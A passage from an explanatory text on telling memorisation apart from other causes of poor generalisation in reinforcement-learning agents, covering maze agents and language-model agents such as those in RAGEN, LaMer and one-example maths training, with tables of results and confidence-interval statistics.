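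Forced waiting is therefore a useful test for any agent with memory. If the agent then stops looping and solves the level, it probably needed the time. If it keeps looping, the loops have another cause. Waiting cannot help an agent without memory in an unchanging maze, because its network computes the same action probabilities at every step. Agent-1, which spent 200 steps in one corner, had no memory, so it cannot have been gaining time to plan.

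### Memorisation behind competent play

Conversely, an agent that moves well may still have memorised its training levels. Zhang and colleagues created a clear example by randomising the rewards in their maze game. In each training level, each object's reward had a 50% chance of being reversed, so a diamond might give −1 and a bomb +1. The reversals stayed the same whenever the level came up again. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and left the held-out levels unchanged.

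An object's appearance no longer indicated its value, so the agent had to recognise the level to know what to collect. The table shows the results in the open-room mazes, averaged over the top three agents with convolutional networks.

| Training levels with random rewards | Training return | Held-out return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

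The agents memorised 1,000 levels almost perfectly but could not fully memorise 10,000. A player who collected each of the four objects with probability one half and then took the key would average 0.1 on the held-out levels, slightly better than the agents trained on 1,000 levels.

Zhang and colleagues followed one agent trained on 1,000 such levels, Agent-3, through a training maze in which the usual rewards of all four objects were reversed. From a random start, it collected both valuable objects, avoided the harmful ones and reached the key in about 50 steps. With sticky actions, it lost a point when a repeated action pushed it into a harmful object, but otherwise it played optimally. It had learned to navigate by practising in so many mazes, but it had memorised which objects to collect in each one.

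Watching Agent-3 in its training levels, however long, could not have revealed that it had memorised which objects were valuable, even with random starts and sticky actions. Testing it on held-out levels reveals this at once, because the agent cannot know which objects are valuable there. The experiment shows that good navigation is not evidence against memorisation. It does not show how often agents memorise in this way when rewards follow a consistent rule, because Zhang and colleagues designed the game so that a good score on new levels was impossible.

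### Causes and tests

| Explanation | Behaviour on training levels | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised routes or states | Good | Fails on held-out levels of equal difficulty, and often after a distant random start |
| Memorised rewards, with general navigation | Good, even with sticky actions and random starts | Moves well on held-out levels but collects the wrong objects |
| Too little training | Poor | More training or exploration improves both training and held-out returns |
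| Missing information | Gets stuck where different situations look alike | Recovers when the evaluator reveals the hidden part |
| Wrong goal | Good | Succeeds in new layouts with the goal in its usual place |
| Irrelevant visual cue | Good | Fails when only the appearance of a training level changes |
| Harder test levels | Good | An agent trained on many levels does badly on the same test levels |
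| Time to compute | Loops briefly, then succeeds | Loops disappear after forced waiting |

### How much evidence a diagnosis needs

An evaluator who chooses a few rollouts after watching them can support almost any of these explanations. If an agent gets stuck in 5% of rollouts, an evaluator who watches 20 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one stuck rollout, and could present it as typical. Wang and colleagues warn of the same selection bias when researchers examine an agent's memory through a single rollout, and they average over many instead. As with probe states, the evaluator should choose the levels in advance, along with the number of rollouts and the definition of "stuck".

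The choice of which agents to report also matters. Zhang and colleagues reported only their best training runs, to exclude those that had failed. This is sensible for studying agents that have mastered their training levels, but it does not show what a typical run produces.

Even with a fair selection, a percentage from a limited number of rollouts is only an estimate. If x of n rollouts get stuck, the observed share is p = x/n, and the 95% Wilson interval for the true share is

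[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If 30 of 100 rollouts get stuck, this interval runs from about 22% to 40%. It also works when no rollouts get stuck. With none stuck in 10, the true share could still be as high as 28%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same interval for training runs, giving a range of 0% to 7.1% when none of 50 runs reaches a certain stage.

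The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent. If the agent is run ten times on each of ten levels, a single awkward level can trap it ten times. One rollout on each of 100 levels is therefore better evidence for a claim about new levels in general.

A claim about a training method also needs several agents, each trained separately and preferably on its own random set of levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one training run "an anecdote". Suppose five agents get stuck in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of rollouts. Their average is 30%, as in the earlier example, but the usual 95% interval for the mean is now about 10% to 50%, however many rollouts each agent completed.

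Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that conclusions from averages alone could differ substantially from those of a fuller statistical analysis, and they recommend reporting confidence intervals. With few runs, even these intervals can mislead. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) tested a common method of estimating them by repeatedly resampling the results, and concluded that reliable comparisons between algorithms needed at least 100 runs per algorithm in each environment. Such comparisons often involve small differences. But if each of ten agents gets stuck in about 2% of rollouts on training levels and 60% on held-out levels of equal difficulty, ten agents are enough to establish that the new levels are the problem.

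## Do language-model agents show the same signs?

A language model can work as an agent if a program carries out the actions it writes. The model reads a description of the situation, writes an action such as "open the fridge", and then reads what happened. Developers often train these agents further with reinforcement learning, using the same kinds of algorithm that are used to train maze agents.

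But language-model agents differ from maze agents in important ways. A maze agent chooses among a few fixed actions, often sees only the current state, and starts from random weights. A language-model agent writes its actions in tokens (words or pieces of words), can usually look back at the whole transcript of the task, and starts with what it learned in pretraining, when it was trained to predict a huge collection of text.

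### Estimating the probability of an action

If the agent writes its action directly, the probability of an action a after a transcript h is the product of the probabilities of its tokens w₁, …, w_k:

π(a|h) = p(w₁|h) · p(w₂|h, w₁) · … · p(w_k|h, w₁, …, w_{k−1}).

Suppose the model gives "open" a probability of 0.9 as the first token. After "open", it gives "the" 0.8 and "fridge" 0.1, and after "open the" it gives "fridge" 0.5. If we ignore the token that ends the action, "open the fridge" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and "open fridge" has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both do the same thing, so we need to add their probabilities, as with the duplicate actions in Procgen.

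Most agents write some reasoning before they act. The probability of the action is then an average over every text z that the model might write first:

π(a|h) = Σ_z p(z|h) · p(a|h, z).

There are far too many possible texts to add up, so the evaluator has to estimate the probability by sampling:

1. Save the transcript up to the chosen point, including the instructions.
2. Let the model continue from that point many times, stopping at its next action without carrying it out.
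3. Match each continuation to one of the environment's actions, and count invalid ones separately.
4. Divide the count for each action by the number of continuations.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 of a model's answers to a maths problem. Of these, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% were 12.8. The 95% Wilson intervals for these shares are about 49% to 66% and 3% to 12%, so 128 samples are enough to identify the most common answer but give only a rough estimate of how often the rarer one occurs.

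Rare actions matter most in a trap. If the only action that leads out has a probability of 0.002, there is just a 23% chance that it appears at all in 128 samples. A better method is to keep the n sampled reasoning texts z₁, …, z_n, read the probability of the action after each one, and take the average:

π(a|h) ≈ (1/n) · [p(a|h, z₁) + … + p(a|h, z_n)].

Each text then contributes to the estimate even if the model chose a different action after it. The evaluator still needs enough texts to include any unusual line of reasoning that would lead to the rare action.

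The estimate also depends on the temperature, the number by which the logits are divided before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they would have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5. The evaluator should therefore sample at the temperature the agent will use in practice.

### What the transcript changes

When a language-model agent returns to a room, its transcript is longer and includes what it has already tried, so its action probabilities can change between visits, unlike those of a maze agent without memory. The language-model agent can therefore break out of a loop even when it acts greedily, and the earlier formula for exit times may not apply.

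An evaluator can test how the agent responds to its own failures by placing it in the same situation with different histories. For example, the agent could stand before a locked door after zero, one or three failed attempts to open it. If the probability that it tries the door stays the same, the agent is not using the evidence in its transcript. If the probability rises with the number of failures, the earlier attempts are making the agent more likely to repeat the same action in a loop.

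Language models can also repeat themselves within a single answer, writing the same sentence until they reach the length limit. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, makes this more likely. A sentence can become more probable each time it recurs, even in models trained without reinforcement learning. Such repetition would therefore suggest memorised training tasks only if a model repeated itself on held-out tasks but not on training tasks of similar length and difficulty.

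### Four small environments and the echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied how language-model agents change during reinforcement learning. They used four environments:

- In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. The safe option always pays 0.15, while the risky one pays 1 with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise nothing.
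- In Sokoban, it pushes one box onto a target in a 6-by-6 grid.
- In FrozenLake, the ice is slippery, so it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time.
- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

The main experiments used a model with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three environments and one with 3 billion for WebShop. Both are very small by 2026 standards.

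In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Before training, the model's answers in Bandit discussed what a dragon or a phoenix might symbolise. After 150 training steps, nearly all the answers were the same statement that the agent intended to choose Dragon, with no reason given. Wang and colleagues call this the *echo trap*. Training strengthens a few phrases that earned reward, so the model writes them more often and then learns from its own increasingly repetitive output.

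Repetitive reasoning can still lead to a correct decision. The repetitive answers here were correct because Dragon, the risky option, pays more on average. The echo trap also differs from the memorisation that Zhang and colleagues found in mazes, where agents kept a perfect score on their training levels. Its later stages look more like training breaking down. *RAGEN* reports success on a fixed set of 256 test prompts per environment but gives no separate figure for training prompts, so its results cannot show whether there was a generalisation gap.

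The team looked for measurements that would give warning of a collapse:

| Measurement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting state | In FrozenLake it dropped sharply at step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90 |
| Entropy of the output | Fell steadily in a successful run, while sudden rises or erratic changes often came with a collapse |
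| Gradient norm, the size of the change that training calls for | Spiked at step 170 in Bandit, 110 in Sokoban and 90 in FrozenLake, after which recovery was unlikely |

The spread did not always give early warning. In Sokoban, it fell at the same time as the average reward, at around step 10. But training only on the starting states with the largest spread helped. In FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it.

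### More varied starting states

Wang and colleagues also varied how many starting puzzles the agent saw in each update, while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. They trained agents on ordinary Sokoban and tested them on three kinds of task, including Sokoban with different symbols for the walls, boxes and targets.

| Rollouts per starting puzzle | Sokoban, usual symbols | Sokoban, new symbols | FrozenLake |
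|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 25.4% | 21.5% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 22.3% | 12.5% |

With four rollouts per puzzle instead of 32, each update covered eight times as many puzzles, and the agents scored about 5 and 4 percentage points higher on the two unfamiliar tasks. These gains could be due to chance, since each test used only 256 prompts. With one rollout per puzzle, there was no other attempt at the same puzzle to compare it with, and the agent's score in FrozenLake fell.

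This experiment varied the number of puzzles per update, not the total number of training levels, so it does not repeat the earlier ones with mazes and CoinRun. In a simple test of appearance, the agents did about as well with new symbols as with the usual ones, so they cannot have relied heavily on the exact characters.

Some of the transcripts in *RAGEN* resemble the maze agents' loops. In WebShop, a 0.5-billion-parameter agent looking for a beige pillow wrote the same sentence of reasoning at its second, third and ninth turns, and selected black at the ninth. In FrozenLake, an agent of the same size repeated a fixed plan regardless of the outcome. A 3-billion-parameter agent completed a different WebShop task without getting stuck, and Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to model size. There is no particular reason to attribute the loops to memorisation, because there is only one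 transcript for each agent and no comparison with familiar tasks.

### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

Anyone who reads the output can see the echo trap. A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), describes a less visible problem called *template collapse*. The agent's reasoning still varies from one sample to the next, so its entropy is high, but it hardly depends on the task.

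They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory,

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X),

where X is the input and Z the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z|X) is the variety among samples for the same input, which ordinary entropy measures. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. In template collapse, H(Z|X) stays high while I(X;Z) falls towards zero.

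The team estimates the mutual information between puzzles and reasoning by taking a text that the model wrote for one puzzle and calculating how probable the same text would be after each of the other puzzles in the batch. If the reasoning fits its own puzzle, it should be most probable after that puzzle. With 64 puzzles, guessing would identify the right one 1.6% of the time. One version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success across training runs, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore a better predictor of success than entropy, though its correlation is still modest.

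The proposed cause is a weak learning signal. GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, compares several rollouts from the same starting state. If they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The only remaining updates come from terms such as the entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the original model, which act in much the same way on every input. Wang, Gui and colleagues trained separate agents on four groups of tasks, sorted by how much the rewards varied. Both success and mutual information declined steadily from the group with the most varied rewards to the group with the least. Training mainly on tasks with more varied rewards raised the best Sokoban score of one PPO agent from 12.9% to 28.9%.

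Template collapse is almost the opposite of memorisation, because a collapsed policy responds too little to the level it is in, while a policy that has memorised its training levels responds too strongly to the details that identify them. An agent that had memorised its training tasks could therefore do very well on the mutual-information test for those tasks.

### A second attempt at the same board

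Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards success within a single rollout, so an agent gains nothing from a failed attempt that would help it next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this with a training method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure it writes a short reflection, which it can read during the next attempt. If the returns of the three attempts are g₀, g₁ and g₂, training on the first attempt aims to increase

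g₀ + 0.6 · g₁ + 0.36 · g₂.

A first attempt that fails but reveals something useful can therefore still earn reward. The method is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn from experience in a new task.

The version of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives full results for Minesweeper, where the player must deduce which squares hide mines. The base model had 4 billion parameters.

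| Boards solved within | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary method | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |

The ordinary agent failed on 48.0% of the boards at first and solved about 6% of those in its next two attempts. LaMer failed on more boards at first but then solved about 54% of those. The difference resembles that between an agent that repeats its first guess and one that tries something else. In the abstract of a revised version, Jiang and colleagues report a smaller improvement for Minesweeper of 14 percentage points.

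The team also measured how varied the agents' play was. They sampled many rollouts of the same task, grouped those with identical states and actions, and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The untrained model's rollouts varied the most, the ordinary agent's the least, and LaMer's were in between. Variety alone is not enough to play well, since the untrained model solved only 4.5% of the Minesweeper boards at the first attempt. A lack of variety also does not prove memorisation, because an agent that has learned a good general strategy may also play the same way every time.

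A test in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, addresses memorisation more directly. The agents trained on four types of task and were then tested on two new types.

| Success rate on new types of task | Untrained model | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Pick up two objects and put them somewhere | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

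LaMer did best, but ordinary training also helped with both new types of task. An agent that had only memorised its training tasks would not have improved on new ones. LaMer takes two to three times as long to train, because the attempts at each task have to happen one after another.

### New tasks and new environments

For a language-model agent, "new" can mean a new task in a familiar environment, such as a request for a different product in the same shop. This corresponds to a held-out level. It can also mean an entirely different environment, with other rules and commands, which is more like asking a maze agent to play Pong.

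Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured both. They trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text game) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The table gives the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 100.

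| Training environment | Score on new tasks there, before training | After training | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The agents that Xi and colleagues trained improved greatly on new tasks in the same environment. When they trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, their score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, which memorised solutions could hardly explain. But each environment had between 444 and 4,000 training tasks, so the results do not show what happens with only ten. Xi and colleagues also report no scores on the training tasks, so the generalisation gap is unknown.

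The improvements in other environments were much smaller, and BabyAI training lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, which appears at every step, but they did not test this by training an agent without the list. It is doubtful that the list was the whole cause, because the same training raised a smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

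Xi and colleagues used another language model to sort the agents' failures into eight types. One type covers agents that contradict themselves, forget recent results or repeat completed steps. It made up 4.3% of WebShop failures for agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% for agents trained in other environments. In one transcript, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending nearly the same query to the search engine, whereas an agent trained in SearchQA refined its queries and found the answer. This comparison does not include the untrained model, so it is unclear whether ALFWorld training caused the repetition.

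There is less evidence that language-model agents choose actions that look good locally but do badly overall. Of the eight failure types, the closest to this is settling on an answer too early without checking it. It made up more than 10% of failures in every setting, including the environments where the agents had trained, so it is not specific to unfamiliar environments.

### Losing skills the model already had

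Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found more harm than Xi and colleagues did. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested them in others. The success rate fell in 16 of 18 combinations of model version, training environment and unfamiliar test environment. For example, training in Sokoban reduced one version's success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%.

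This is better described as forgetting than as memorisation. That version of the model had already trained briefly on WebShop, and it lost much of that skill while practising Sokoban. Forgetting and memorisation both produce an agent that does well in its training environment and badly elsewhere, so evaluators need the score from before training to tell them apart. If the score has fallen, the agent lost a skill it already had, but if it was low from the start and stayed low, the new skill did not transfer. Liu and colleagues started with models that had already practised some of the test environments, which may be one reason they saw more losses than Xi and colleagues.

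Demonstrations reduced the forgetting. The other version of the model had first learned to imitate examples of play in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Its WebShop success rate fell only from 38.3% to 34.0% after Sokoban training. But the examples did not cover Sokoban, and its performance there fell by 36% after WebShop training, while the first version's rose slightly.

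Liu and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in half of the training rollouts. In a household task, for instance, the agent might read that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The average success rate in unfamiliar environments rose in all six combinations they tested, by 6% to 43% relative to training without the extra text. In the Sokoban example, WebShop success rose from 15.0% to 24.8%. The extra text plays a similar role to varied backgrounds in image-based games, because the agent has to find the relevant information each time.

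The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents generalise is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that writing out reasoning before each action did not always improve performance in the training environment but was important for keeping skills in other environments. In *RAGEN*, Bandit agents that reasoned always chose correctly between options with new names, while those that did not reason chose correctly 81% of the time. In Sokoban with new symbols, however, agents that reasoned solved 19% of the puzzles, compared with 26% for those that did not.

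Another approach is to keep one environment and vary the tasks within it. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes training agents on general text tasks inside a computer, where they sometimes have to find the relevant file among unrelated ones. The paper argues that this training improves generalisation without specialised agent data.

### Training on a single maths problem

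The strongest counter-evidence comes from mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem, repeated throughout training, and its accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised it to the same level. Across six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, ten levels were far too few for agents to generalise.

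Another problem that worked well as the only training example was a fairly easy one about the speed of the wind on a sail. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. The answer key was also slightly wrong, giving 12.8 where the precise answer rounds to 12.7. The benefit on other problems therefore cannot have come from learning this answer.

Training accuracy on the sail problem was close to 100% before step 100, but accuracy on the benchmarks kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. After about 1,400 steps, the model's reasoning on the training problem became unintelligible text in several languages, mixed with a correct calculation. On test problems, its reasoning stayed readable and its accuracy stayed high. The damage was visible only on the training problem, whereas a memorising maze agent does well in training and fails elsewhere.

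Nearly every other problem that the team tried as the only training example also improved MATH500 accuracy by about 30 percentage points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned any reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one carefully chosen maths problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked even better.

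Part of the improvement came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, rather than from better mathematics. The same was true of training on the larger set. In another experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded the model only for producing more varied output, and its MATH500 accuracy still rose by 27.4 percentage points, so much of the skill must already have been in the model.

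The model may also have seen problems or solutions from MATH500 during pretraining, because the MATH problems had been public for years by then. Reinforcement learning could then improve the score partly by making the model better at recalling them. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported progress such contamination explains. One of the six benchmarks, AIME 2025, is newer than the model, but the average does not show how much of the improvement came from it. The team also found improvements with models from another developer and on school science questions. The cleanest test would use newly generated problems, just as maze studies use new seeds.

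### Why pretraining makes a difference

An agent that starts from random weights has only its training levels to learn from, and if there are only ten, it can earn full reward without learning to navigate in general. A pretrained model already has many general skills, and training on a single problem may be enough to make it use them more often. The model can then improve on hundreds of problems without learning much that is new.

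If this is right, reinforcement learning should help little when a model starts with almost no relevant skill. Liu and colleagues' results in SciWorld fit this explanation, since their model solved almost no tasks and extensive reinforcement learning did not help until they had trained it on expert demonstrations. The two maths problems that failed to produce the usual improvement also fit, because the model hardly ever solved them.

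The results in *RAGEN* are consistent with this. Larger models did much better than smaller ones in Bandit and WebShop, where knowledge of language helps, but only slightly better in Sokoban and FrozenLake, which have little in common with ordinary text. WebShop training also avoided the early collapse seen in Bandit and Sokoban. These environments differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining. A direct test would train a pretrained model and a randomly initialised one on the same ten levels and compare them on the same held-out levels.
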